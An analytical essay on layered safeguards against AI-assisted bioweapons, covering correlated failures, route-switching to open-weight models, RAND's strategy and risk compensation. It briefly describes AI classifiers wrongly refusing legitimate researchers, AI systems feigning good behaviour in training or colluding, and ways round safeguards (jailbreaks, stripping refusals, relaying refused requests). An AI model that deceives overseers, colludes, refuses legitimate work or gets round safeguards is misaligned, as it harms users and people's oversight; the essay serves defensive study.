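Dung and Mai examined how far AI safety techniques share weaknesses, in what they believe is the first dedicated study of the question. They assessed seven techniques for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave well of their own accord, against seven conditions that might cause the techniques to fail. These conditions include a sudden jump in AI capability, systems that pretend to be well-behaved during training, and training whose effects do not carry over safely to new situations.

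The three techniques easiest to add to today's models share almost all their weaknesses. They are having people rate a model's answers, having an AI rate them, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. According to the paper, the last two are vulnerable to the same six of the seven conditions. Human rating is vulnerable to five of those six; the exception is collusion between AI systems, because no second AI is involved. A developer who uses all three therefore has fewer than three independent layers of protection.

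Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, which may expose a system that is only pretending to be safe. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly, and it may work in several conditions where debate would not. The only weakness the paper clearly assigns to both is unsafe behaviour in new situations. But nobody has shown that debate can be built into a leading general-purpose model, so combining the two is still a proposal for research.

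Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often favour techniques that fail in different conditions over more reliable ones that fail in the same conditions. The calculation with the mediocre fourth safeguard supports the same choice. However, Dung and Mai estimate no probabilities, and two techniques vulnerable to the same condition don't necessarily fail on the same occasion. They call their analysis exploratory, and their table and text are inconsistent on two of the seven conditions for one technique, iterated amplification.

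Dung and Mai's general point about correlation applies fully to misuse, but their particular findings apply only in part. Safeguards against misuse may also fail when capabilities jump or when training does not carry over to unfamiliar requests. Systems that deceive their developers are mainly a different problem, since a misused model may be doing just what its user asks. More importantly, the study leaves out monitoring, adversarial testing and governance. Most of the techniques it compares are ways of training the model, which would count as a single layer in a plan against misuse. Dung and Mai think the omitted measures are promising additions to defence in depth because they differ so much from the techniques in the study. The overlap they found is therefore a warning about relying on several kinds of training, but it is little evidence about whether a classifier and a check on a DNA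 customer's identity would fail together.

### Balanced protection

Accidents hit the weakness shared by the three safeguards 5% of the time, by chance. An attacker can choose how to attack, so once he has found the weakness, he can exploit it every time.

An attacker looking for a way past three safeguards, each of which misses one attempt in ten, needs about a thousand independent tries on average if the safeguards fail independently, but only about twenty if half of each safeguard's misses have a cause common to all three. Combined safeguards can therefore be much weaker against a persistent attacker than separate tests of each one suggest.

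An attacker can also choose his route. The product rule applies to barriers that he must pass one after another, but a system may have several entrances, and he needs only one. Suppose his chance of getting dangerous help from a model is 1% through the company's website, 1% through its programming interface and 20% through a reseller. If he picked an entrance at random, he would succeed 7.3% of the time, but if he knows these figures, he will go to the reseller and succeed 20% of the time.

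Making the website ten times as secure does nothing to stop him, but halving his chance at the reseller brings the figure down to 10%. *Balanced protection* means making the easiest route about as hard as the others before strengthening protection on all of them together.

Suppose an attacker can take either of two routes, each with a 40% chance of success, and every million dollars a company spends on securing a route halves his chance there. If the company spends four million on one route, his chance there falls to 2.5%, but he takes the other, where it is still 40%. If it spends two million on each, his chance is 10% whichever he takes, a quarter of the 40% he has when all the money goes to one route.

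Routes that lead to less harm can reasonably have weaker protection. In the bird flu case, leaving Anthropic's weaker models open was a mistake only if they gave enough help to matter. A company should therefore balance expected harm across the routes, which for each route is the attacker's chance of success multiplied by the harm that success would allow.

An attacker may not know which route is weakest. Finding out takes time and may leave traces, so the risk often lies between that of the average route and that of the weakest. Anyone guarding against a catastrophe should still assume a risk close to that of the weakest route, since the most dangerous attackers are likely to search most carefully.

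### One strong barrier or many weak ones

Because attackers look for weaknesses, building many layers may not be a defender's best choice. Money and staff spent on a fifth layer are not available for the first, a drawback that people who recommend defence in depth rarely mention.

The best argument for spreading effort across several barriers is that improving a single barrier becomes more and more expensive. Once a company has made its classifier quite good, the same money may prevent more harm if spent on DNA screening. Several barriers also let society use more kinds of skill, since a virologist who cannot improve a classifier may be able to improve outbreak monitoring. They protect against mistakes too, because people are bad at proving that a real system has no flaws, and even software that experts have checked thoroughly turns out to have them.

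However, a sufficiently skilled attacker may get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort, in which case one very strong layer may be worth more than many weak ones. For example, a second ordinary antivirus program will not stop a state's hackers if they can exploit software flaws that nobody else knows about.

Ten weak barriers that each take an attacker ten hours can be a better or worse defence than one strong barrier that takes sixty, depending on whether the effort adds up. If each weak barrier needs a new method, all ten take a hundred hours and are the better defence. If what he learns from the first lets him pass each of the others in an hour, all ten take only nineteen hours, and the single barrier is better because it takes more than three times as long.

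Three independent safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks together miss only 0.1%, a tenth as many as a single safeguard that misses 1%. But if about 9% of each safeguard's misses have a common cause that defeats all three, the combination does no better than the single safeguard, and with more overlap it does worse. Tests could easily fail to detect an overlap of that size.

Extra layers also make a system more complicated. Parts interfere with each other, each new part may have flaws, and eventually nobody understands the whole system well enough to say whether it is safe. A small team, such as a company with one safety engineer, may also get more protection from one finished safeguard than from four half-built ones.

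Safety engineers can reply that nobody should choose between depth and quality. They make a barrier as good as they can, then add others because even a good barrier sometimes fails. In this tradition, having other layers does not excuse a bad barrier, just as it does not excuse a missing one under the IAEA group's rules.

That reply answers a common misuse of the idea, but it doesn't solve the problem of limited budgets. The choice is often less stark in AI, because nobody has a filter strong enough to use alone. Withholding a model from the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, comes closest to a single very strong barrier. A company that wants to sell its model widely has to rely on several weaker barriers, and should choose ones that fail for different reasons.

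### RAND's biosecurity strategy

The most developed recent plan of this kind, *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (RAND, August 2026), proposes nine measures against biological attacks that use AI. It covers only disasters at least ten times the scale of Covid-19. Guerra, its lead author, said in a RAND podcast (2026) that Covid-19 caused about 7 million confirmed deaths and the 1918 influenza an estimated 50 to 100 million, so a natural pandemic has already reached roughly this scale.

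The analysts follow an attacker through each stage of an attack: having the first idea, obtaining materials, designing, building and testing an agent, turning it into a weapon, and releasing it. At each stage, they ask what different attackers could do and which measures would hinder them. Guerra calls getting information from a model "one small step" in this process.

| Function | Measures | What they include | Attackers they mainly affect |
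|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict information and AI tools | 3 | Safeguards for open models; vetted access to sensitive systems | Individuals and groups with few resources |
| Restrict materials | 1 | Wider screening of products and customers | Individuals and groups with few resources |
| Detect misuse | 2 | Live monitoring of AI use; shared warning signs | Attackers who can get around the restrictions, as well as weaker ones |
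| Deter attacks | 3 | Early warning; tracing an attack to its source; fast outbreak response | States and well-funded groups |

Guerra points to the controls on human genome data as a precedent for vetted access, because they let approved scientists use the data without making it public. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that she is more concerned about openly available biological tools and datasets than about those of drug companies, which are mostly private already.

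RAND's analysts sorted attackers into six profiles, from a poorly equipped individual or small group to a state whose AI and biology are nearly as advanced as America's. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), they found that groups driven by ideology are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter, whereas states are hard to disrupt but easier to deter.

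Barriers with no technical weakness in common can still fail together if the same attackers can get past all of them. Suppose a hundred groups plan an attack. Ten are rich enough to get around any restriction on AI tools or materials, and the other ninety can't get around either. Each restriction alone would stop the ninety, and both together would stop the same ninety, so the second adds nothing. RAND proposes countering the remaining ten with something other than another restriction.

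Two improvements in defense might together deter a state that neither would deter alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state values a successful attack at 100 points and expects a 50% chance of success. It would lose 200 points if investigators traced the attack to it, which it thinks is 10% likely. Its expected gain is 50 − 20, or 30 points, so it attacks. If a faster outbreak response halves its chance of success, it still expects to gain 5 points. If better investigation instead doubles the chance of being traced, it expects to gain 10. With both improvements, it expects to lose 15 points and does not attack.

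The two measures deter this state only in combination, and Guerra says the strategy needs this kind of mutual reinforcement. They would not deter a sect that does not fear punishment. But the faster response would still halve the sect's chance of success, and the restrictions on tools and materials may stop it earlier.

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides the work into prevention, detection, attribution, response and resilience, and it too treats attribution as a form of deterrence.

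### Why different stages share fewer weaknesses

A single jailbreak may get past several filters on one model, but it does not help an attacker whose DNA order fails the supplier's customer check, and it does not stop a hospital laboratory from noticing an unusual infection. Different organizations run these barriers, using different technology, and an attacker needs different skills to pass each one.

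Weak barriers that fail independently can together protect almost as well as stronger barriers that tend to miss the same attacks. Suppose there are four barriers (safeguards on the model, controls on materials, detection, and outbreak response) and each fails half the time. If their failures are independent, all four fail together 6.25% of the time. Three filters on one model that each stop 90% of attacks, but have half of their misses in common, all fail together about 5% of the time.

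The stages are not fully independent, however. RAND lists three ways in which AI adds to the danger: it can help someone acquire a biological weapon, get around the controls on materials, and create agents that do not exist in nature. A jailbroken model might therefore weaken the barrier on materials too. If attackers who get past the model's safeguards then have a 75% chance of getting the materials, instead of 50%, the combined failure rate in the example rises from 6.25% to 9.4%.

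A new kind of agent could likewise weaken two stages, because suppliers mostly check DNA orders against lists of known dangers and doctors have vaccines mainly for known diseases. ScholarPeer notes that researchers fixed the gap they had found in DNA screening for sequences redesigned by AI. The fix makes the materials stage more independent of the design software, at least until that software improves.

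*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) recommends a measure that deliberately links two stages. Before making DNA, a supplier would screen the records or logs that accompany a design. The supplier gains information it would not otherwise have, but if it relies too heavily on records that are false or incomplete, a failure at the earlier stage may cause its own screening to fail too.

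### Combining warning signs

Organizations can also improve detection by working together. An attacker might question different AI models, ask several DNA companies for quotes and buy equipment from separate sellers. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* sets out RAND's argument that these actions may each look ambiguous alone but form a recognizable pattern when someone sees them together.

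Combining barriers is attractive because the chance that independent barriers all make the same mistake is the product of their individual error rates. Suppose four organizations serve the same million innocent customers, and each finds 1% of them suspicious. Each then has 10,000 suspects, far too many to investigate. If the false alarms are independent, the chance that all four suspect a given innocent customer is one in 100 million, so a list of people suspected by all four would probably contain no innocent customers.

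False alarms can have a common cause too. A vaccine researcher who works on a dangerous virus may ask a model questions, order DNA and buy equipment that all look worrying, all for the same legitimate reason. The combined list would contain many such people, and investigators would still have to distinguish them from attackers. An attacker who divides the work among several accomplices may stay off the list unless someone connects their activities.

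According to RAND, no company or government alone can provide the system needed to share warning signs. If such a system broke down or an attacker gained access to it, all the organizations that depended on it would lose some of their ability to detect misuse at the same time. Each should therefore keep its own alarms and use the shared system in addition to them.

Much of this remains a plan. Guerra says that today's safeguards are scattered across companies, governments and countries and "are not designed to work together". A workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (CGSR, 2026) similarly concludes that, in biodefence more broadly, most of the necessary technology exists but nobody has yet combined it into a defence in depth. RAND finds that several of its nine measures lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone,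 and ScholarPeer reports that the hardest would take more than four years to build. Until then, more depends on the barriers already in place, including the filters that AI companies run on their own models.

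## When attackers can go round the barrier

An attacker stopped by a company's filter may find the same help in another company's model, in an open-weight model on his own computer, or in textbooks. The filter's value therefore depends on how good those alternatives are.

### The next-best route

Blocking an attacker's best route lowers his chance of success only to that of his next best route. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability 5% using a hosted model, 4% using an open-weight model and 1% using neither. If a perfect barrier blocks the hosted model, the attacker switches to the open-weight model and his chance falls from 5% to 4%. The barrier therefore removes one fifth of the risk, whereas it would remove four fifths if the open-weight model were not available.

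| Routes closed | Attacker's best remaining route | Chance of success | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hosted model | 5% | None |
| Hosted model | Open-weight model | 4% | One fifth |
| Open-weight model | Hosted model | 5% | None |
| Both | No AI | 1% | Four fifths |

Closing only the open-weight route does not reduce the risk, because the attacker was not going to use it. But if the hosted route is already closed, closing the open-weight route removes three fifths of the original risk. The two barriers are therefore worth much more together than the sum of their separate values.

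A company balancing how well it protects its own website and its resellers faces the same problem, but it can strengthen whichever entrance is weakest. It cannot control another developer's model. Once its filter has cut this attacker's chance of success with the hosted model to 4%, he does just as well with the open one, so improving the filter further does not lower his overall chance.

The rule assumes that attackers know their options and can switch freely. If instead 60% of blocked attackers move to the open-weight model, 30% carry on without AI and 10% give up, their average chance of success is 2.7%, and the barrier removes 46% of the risk. No one knows how many attackers would switch.

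AI developers already use this kind of comparison to justify releases. Before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to perform malicious tasks and concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares Meta's programming model with three similar open models on chemical and biological tests. It finds Meta's model no more capable than the others and judges that open release is unlikely to add catastrophic risk. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with twelve open models on biological tests and rates Beam's effect on the risk as "Limited".

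In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that the baseline for OpenAI's comparison shifts with each release. If each new open model raises an attacker's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points over the last, every developer can truthfully report a small change, but after ten releases the chance has risen from 4% to 6%.

The next-best-route rule can also badly understate the value of a policy that covers all developers at once, because it measures the effect of changing one thing while everything else stays the same. Suppose the hosted route is closed and two open models each give the attacker a 4% chance of success. Withdrawing only one model changes nothing, so each developer can truthfully say that its own release adds no risk. But if neither model existed, the attacker's chance would be 1%.

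### Two tests for a restriction

Critics of restrictions on open models have used similar reasoning to demand better evidence. In *Propaganda or Science*, a 2023 essay, the blogger 1a3orn proposed two tests that any case for banning such models on biological grounds should pass:

1. The model must supply information that people cannot easily get from other sources, such as the internet and textbooks.
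2. The lack of that information must be a significant obstacle to making a biological weapon.

Training a model to withhold the recipe for gunpowder fails the first test, because the recipe is in encyclopedias. To illustrate the second, 1a3orn points out that the main obstacle to making an atomic bomb is getting refined uranium, so governments can control the uranium and leave physics textbooks alone. If knowledge were only 0.1% of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, a model that supplied all the knowledge would hardly increase the danger.

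That last step needs care because an attacker must succeed at every stage. Suppose he has a 50% chance of working out what to do and a 2% chance of then doing it in a laboratory, which gives him a 1% chance overall. A model that raises the first figure to 100% doubles his overall chance, even though the laboratory work is much harder. If he already had a 99% chance of working out what to do, the same model would barely raise his overall chance. The second test should therefore measure how often attackers fail at the stage where the model helps, however hard the other stages are.

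1a3orn applied the tests to the biological evidence cited in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which argued that some highly capable models are too dangerous to publish. Apart from statements by AI companies that had not released their data, the only evidence was one experiment in which small groups of students used chatbots to plan a biological attack. No group did the same exercise with only the internet, so the experiment could not show what the chatbots had added.

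Later studies included that comparison. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed three of them. RAND's study had 45 participants and OpenAI's had 100, 50 of whom had doctorates in biology. Neither found a statistically significant advantage for people with a language model. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not fully publish its methods. The paper concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk beyond that of the internet, and that concern about AI and biology went further than the evidence supported.

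They also argued for studying every stage of an attack. Getting information is an early stage. An attacker must still make the agent and spread it, and the review cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. No study they knew of had measured how better information affects those later stages.

The review is a good reason to distrust confident claims from 2023, but weaker evidence that the models were harmless. A small study can easily miss a real effect, and the reviewers note the small samples and do not rule out danger from more capable models. Several reviewers worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, and Mistral is known for its open-weight models. Others came from universities and an independent institute.

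Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, take the opposite view. Sceptics often appeal to tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists pick up through lab work and find hard to explain. Brent and McKelvey reply that much of it consists of separate abilities, each of which a model may be able to put into words. Finding out who is right required testing novices in a laboratory.

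### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They gave 77 participants, chosen at random, access to leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The models ran without safety classifiers.

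The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless stand-in and told participants the goal of each task but not how to reach it. The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

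Four of the 77 people with AI completed the sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates is wide, running from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

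Other measures favoured the group with AI. More of its members succeeded at growing cells (69%, against 55% of the other group), and they did so about six days earlier. The researchers also divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed the step in 21 cases. After seeing the results, they pooled the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes both no effect and a small reduction in success.

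If the estimate held for a whole attack, an attacker with a 1% chance of success without AI would have a 1.42% chance with it. A perfect barrier on every AI model would then remove 30% of the risk, or 62% at the top of the interval. An attack involves many tasks, and in principle a small advantage at each could compound into a large one. An attack that required five independent tasks, each 1.42 times as likely to succeed with AI, would be nearly six times as likely to succeed. The trial showed no sign of such compounding across its three core tasks, for which the model's estimate was 1.32.

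The result that matters most for the second test is that about 94% of both groups failed. A 2025 chatbot did not supply what these novices lacked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. The models were often wrong about which DNA sequences and materials to use, and a novice may not recognize a wrong answer. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. On the other side, five people with no AI and almost no training completed the sequence in eight weeks, so the practical skills are not an absolute barrier either.

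The trial left out parts of a real attack that might be harder still, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and participants had only four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case. Ordinary users have since gained access to much better tools. By June 2026 anyone could download GLM-5.2, which roughly matched a model newer than any in the trial.

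### Open-weight models as the main substitute

If a hosted model refuses an attacker, the most obvious alternative is an open-weight model. In its 2026 tests, RAND found that open models' refusals were cheap to remove and that the models' capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of leading models. Guerra says that many capable actors could get a highly capable model and strip out its refusals. An attacker may not need to do this, since Özcan and colleagues report that others have already published thousands of altered versions of advanced open models.

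*Guardrails Under Test*, an article in CTC Sentinel, a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, notes that removing refusals from the largest models is an uncertain process that often degrades them. This gives some protection against novices, who are least able to tell when a damaged model is wrong.

In the example, the open-weight model gave the attacker a 4% chance, but the real figure is unknown, and few developers have tried to find it. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four kinds of testing that suit open models and reviewed 37 model families released from January 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none. Anyone who claims that a hosted safeguard is pointless or valuable is therefore guessing at the most important figure.

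### Open models that resist tampering

Any safeguard on a downloaded model has to be part of the weights. Researchers are trying to make such safeguards *tamper-resistant*, meaning they survive when someone retrains or edits the model. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. Another is *unlearning*, which means trying to erase the knowledge after training. A third is to train the model so that later attempts to restore a dangerous ability work poorly. Researchers measure success by how much retraining it takes to bring the ability back.

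Guerra calls tamper resistance the ideal but says it is unclear whether anyone will ever achieve it. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge the common criticisms that the methods weaken useful abilities and that determined users can still undo them, but they think it is far too early to dismiss the research.

The cost of undoing a safeguard also falls over time, for the same reasons that Toner expects any fixed capability to become cheaper. If it costs $10,000 today and the cost falls by three quarters each year, it will be about $160 in three years. Even for a very good safeguard, the cost of undoing it is limited to that of training a comparable model from scratch, since nobody would pay more than that to restore an ability.

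Attackers can also switch between open models. Suppose one developer carefully filters its training data and halves an attacker's chance of success with its model, from 4% to 2%. If that is the only good open model, a perfect barrier on the hosted model now removes three fifths of the risk instead of one fifth. If a rival publishes an equally capable model without the filtering, the attacker uses that one, and the barrier again removes only one fifth. Tamper resistance is therefore most valuable when nearly every leading developer adopts it, including developers in other countries. At least eight of the twelve open models used for comparison with Beam come from Chinese companies.

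A less ambitious proposal is to leave only the most dangerous abilities out of open models. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biological tests for AI agents, suggests that developers suppress the ability to evade DNA screening in all models, while accredited researchers could still get help with designing DNA fragments or controlling laboratory robots. This would hinder legitimate science less than filtering out all virology, but it is just as vulnerable to one developer declining to take part.

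### Opposite conclusions from a small gap

Some people argue that if open models are only a little worse than hosted ones, safeguards on hosted models are pointless, because they inconvenience honest users while a serious attacker downloads a slightly older open model. Others conclude that developers should delay or restrict open releases, because otherwise the safeguards will achieve little.

The table near the start of this section supports part of each argument. When the open route is available, the hosted safeguard removes only one fifth of the risk, as its critics would expect. But their conclusion follows only if the gap between hosted and open models stays small. Open models are four to seven months behind in cyber ability, so the gap may be wide just after a big advance and narrow a few months later. While the gap is wide, the hosted safeguard may prevent a good deal of harm, and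 those are the months when defenders most need the time.

*Beyond the Binary* (2025), a report by Özcan and colleagues, argues for restricting release. Because nobody can recall a published model, they want developers to show that a model is safe before publishing it, and to meet stricter conditions for more capable models. The most capable might be available only to verified users. Developers currently have no common standard, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

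MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that the US administration's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models, although little about the programme is public. If so, the government is reviewing only the models whose developers can still correct a mistake after release.

More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers in July 2026 not to ban open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied that open weights are at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

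The break-in at Hugging Face gives the companies' argument some support. Hugging Face turned to an open model because the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable had wrongly classified its investigation as an attack. Defenders go round barriers too, and a delay in open release would have stopped Hugging Face from doing so.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In his 2025 essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimates that releasing them would lead to around 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if all such models stayed closed and had high-quality safeguards.

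Most of this figure comes from a small chance of an enormous disaster. Greenblatt puts deaths from Covid-19 at about 30 million, well above the 7 million confirmed deaths, and thinks open models of this kind would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". Multiplying 30 million by 0.1% gives 30,000 deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the added chance has to be about 0.33%, or some of the pandemics have to be deadlier than Covid-19, and Greenblatt expects the worst cases to dominate the total.

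The estimate depends heavily on how many people would attempt such an attack with at least slight competence, which nobody knows. Greenblatt thinks a few well-publicized incidents could inspire imitators, as mass shootings have. One reader replied that terrorists have long had cheap ways to kill many people and have seldom used them. Another reader thought the 0.1% figure was too low.

He calls the estimate quite uncertain but believes relevant experts would give similar figures. It is one person's judgement, and no data support its most important input. It also applies only to models that have reached the stated level of ability. Greenblatt gave a 35% chance that OpenAI's o3, with skilled prompting, had already reached that level. Participants in the laboratory trial could use o3 along with other models, and the trial found at most a modest benefit, though few participants were skilled at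 prompting. In August 2026 Guerra told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology.

Greenblatt does not conclude that people should campaign against open release at this level, because he worries more about future AI systems escaping human control, to which he gives roughly a 30% chance. He thinks open models reduce that risk by helping outside researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do. Without that benefit, he would consider the releases harmful on balance. He does not campaign for them either, since they would impose "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. One reader doubted the gain because they had seen little sign that safety researchers used the largest open models. Someone who accepts the estimated death toll but gives less weight to loss of control, or to open models' help in preventing it, has reason to favour delaying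 release.

The figure compares a world that has open models at this level of ability with one that has none, so it is not the expected harm from one more release. Once several such models are available, another of equal ability adds far fewer deaths, and delaying it saves few lives.

Greenblatt supports partial measures as well. He guesses that filtering virology out of the training data, or making a model unlearn it, might cut the risk from an open model to a half or a third, even though a terrorist could retrain the model. If his estimate of the deaths from such a model is roughly right, halving the risk would save 50,000 lives a year in expectation.

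### What switching costs each side

An attacker who leaves a hosted model usually loses something. He has to learn that a good substitute exists, choose among many versions and find a way to run it. A large model needs expensive hardware or a rented server, and the rental company may have its own rules. The substitute's answers may also be worse. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* that Anthropic's classifiers kept a bird flu researcher from its stronger models. The researcher had to rely on weaker ones, which still helped with study planning, data analysis, interpreting experiments and writing.

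The trouble of switching to an open model adds to the barrier's value. If it lowers the attacker's chance of success with the open model from 4% to 3%, a perfect barrier on the hosted model removes two fifths of the risk instead of one fifth. Switching is hardest for people who are bad with computers, who may include some good biologists. But intermediaries can make it almost effortless, as the relay service did for its customers by automatically passing requests to other models when Claude refused them.

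If an attacker switches to an open model on a private computer, neither the defender nor anyone else can see what they ask it. Anthropic found its five biological cases because the users' conversations passed through its servers. The company's report, as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, describes AI providers as having "threat-relevant visibility" that even governments lack.

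Outside researchers can see only part of what happens on such computers. Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026) describes a 293-day study by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys of open models running on machines that anyone could reach through the internet. The companies found thousands of deployments, including hundreds with their safeguards deliberately removed. They could read the standing instructions in about a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity. A careful attacker would keep his machine off the internet, so a study like this would miss it.

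The benefit of blocking an attacker can be cancelled if he moves to a model that nobody monitors. Suppose an attacker using the hosted model would have a 5% chance of success without monitoring, and the provider would catch 30% of attackers in time. Monitoring then lowers his chance to 3.5%. If a strict filter drives him to an unmonitored open model that gives him a 4% chance, the filter has slightly increased the risk. An attacker who knew how good the monitoring was would have chosen the open model from the start, so the filter raises the risk only from attackers who underestimate the monitoring. A blocked request can also alert investigators before the attacker leaves, as happened in the chikungunya case.

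Some barriers are harder to go round because every route passes through them. Whichever model the attacker uses, he may still need to buy DNA. If better screening halves his chance of getting it, his overall chance of success falls from 5% to 2.5% with the hosted model, from 4% to 2% with the open one and from 1% to 0.5% with neither. Screening then removes half of the risk, compared with one fifth for a perfect barrier on the hosted model. Greenblatt thinks that much better screening, with serious checks on customers, could eliminate most of the risk from amateurs, though not from AI that helps experts to invent new weapons. However, an attacker can still get round the screening if even one capable supplier does not check its customers.

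## How a partial barrier can create false security

Most of the failures described so far leave people about as safe as they would be without the safeguard. If an attacker can switch to an open-weight model, a company's filter is a waste of money, but it does not add to the danger. A barrier does harm only if it changes something else for the worse, most likely the behaviour of the people who trust it. Suppose a town builds a levee that holds back ordinary floods, and hundreds of families then move onto the land behind it. A flood that comes over the top may drown more people than if the town had built nothing.

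### The condition for harm

In the simplest model, total risk is exposure multiplied by the risk per unit of exposure. For the levee, exposure is the number of people living behind it. For an AI model, it might be the number of people who can use the model, or the amount of help the model could give them. If a barrier cuts the risk per unit by a share *r* while exposure grows by a factor *g*, total risk changes by a factor of

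*g* × (1 − *r*),

and it rises whenever this product exceeds 1. A levee that halves each resident's risk does harm once the population behind it more than doubles. One that removes 90% of the risk does harm only after a tenfold rise.

| Share of risk the barrier removes | Growth in exposure that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times |
| 45% | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
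| 99% | 100 times |

The weaker a barrier is, the smaller the increase in exposure needed to make it harmful overall. The barrier in the first worked example prevented 45% of expected successes, so exposure would have to grow by about 82% to cancel its benefit. If it had prevented only 5%, a 6% increase in exposure would more than cancel the benefit.

How far exposure grows depends on how effective people think the barrier is, and people who think it is perfect have no reason to limit exposure. Suppose the townspeople will accept a fixed amount of total danger. If they believe, correctly, that the levee removes 90% of the risk, they may let the population behind it grow tenfold. The total danger is then the same as before the levee, and ten times as many people have homes, which could be a fair exchange. But if the levee removes only half of the risk, the same growth makes the total danger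 five times what it was before the levee.

### Sagan's warning about guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could make the sites less secure through hidden common-mode errors, shirking and overcompensation.

Sagan warns that an extra safeguard may introduce a new shared weakness, which can lead to a *common-mode error* (another name for a common-cause failure). Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints his example of an aircraft on which 40% of engine failures also disable every other engine, perhaps by starting a fire. Suppose each engine fails on one flight in a hundred. In 10,000 flights, an aircraft with one engine would crash about 100 times, and one with two engines about 80 times,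 because the second engine often keeps it in the air. An aircraft with three engines would crash about 120 times, and one with four about 160 times, because the added engines cause more crashes by disabling the others than they prevent. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis in choosing two engines for its 777.

An extra guard may be disloyal, as in 1984, when two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards shot her dead. Even a loyal backup can be dangerous. Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009) retells a Cold War case from one of Sagan's books, in which the US Air Force kept a B-52 bomber flying over its warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or the line had failed. One of these bombers crashed about seven miles from the station. If it had hit the radar,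 the United States might have believed that a nuclear attack had begun.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof* describes how the builders of the Fermi reactor in Michigan added zirconium plates near the coolant inlet late in construction as a safety upgrade. In 1966 a plate came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. In *Nuclear Power Regulation*, Nichols and Wildavsky criticise regulators for adding safety devices wherever they can, since each new device interacts with the rest of the plant and may create a new hazard.

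*Shirking* means that people do less because they expect others to do the work. This can happen with guards but not with engines, because guards know about each other. Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down. More than 100 people had helped review it. Norman suspects that they missed the mistake partly because there were so many of them, though this case alone can't show that a smaller group would have found it.

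Sagan calls risk compensation *overcompensation*. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986. Two rubber O-rings sealed a joint in its booster rocket, with the second as a backup for the first. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the booster's maker, warned that cold weather might make the first O-ring too slow to close. Thiokol's four senior managers at first supported a delay. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second O-ring, but the cold stiffened both.

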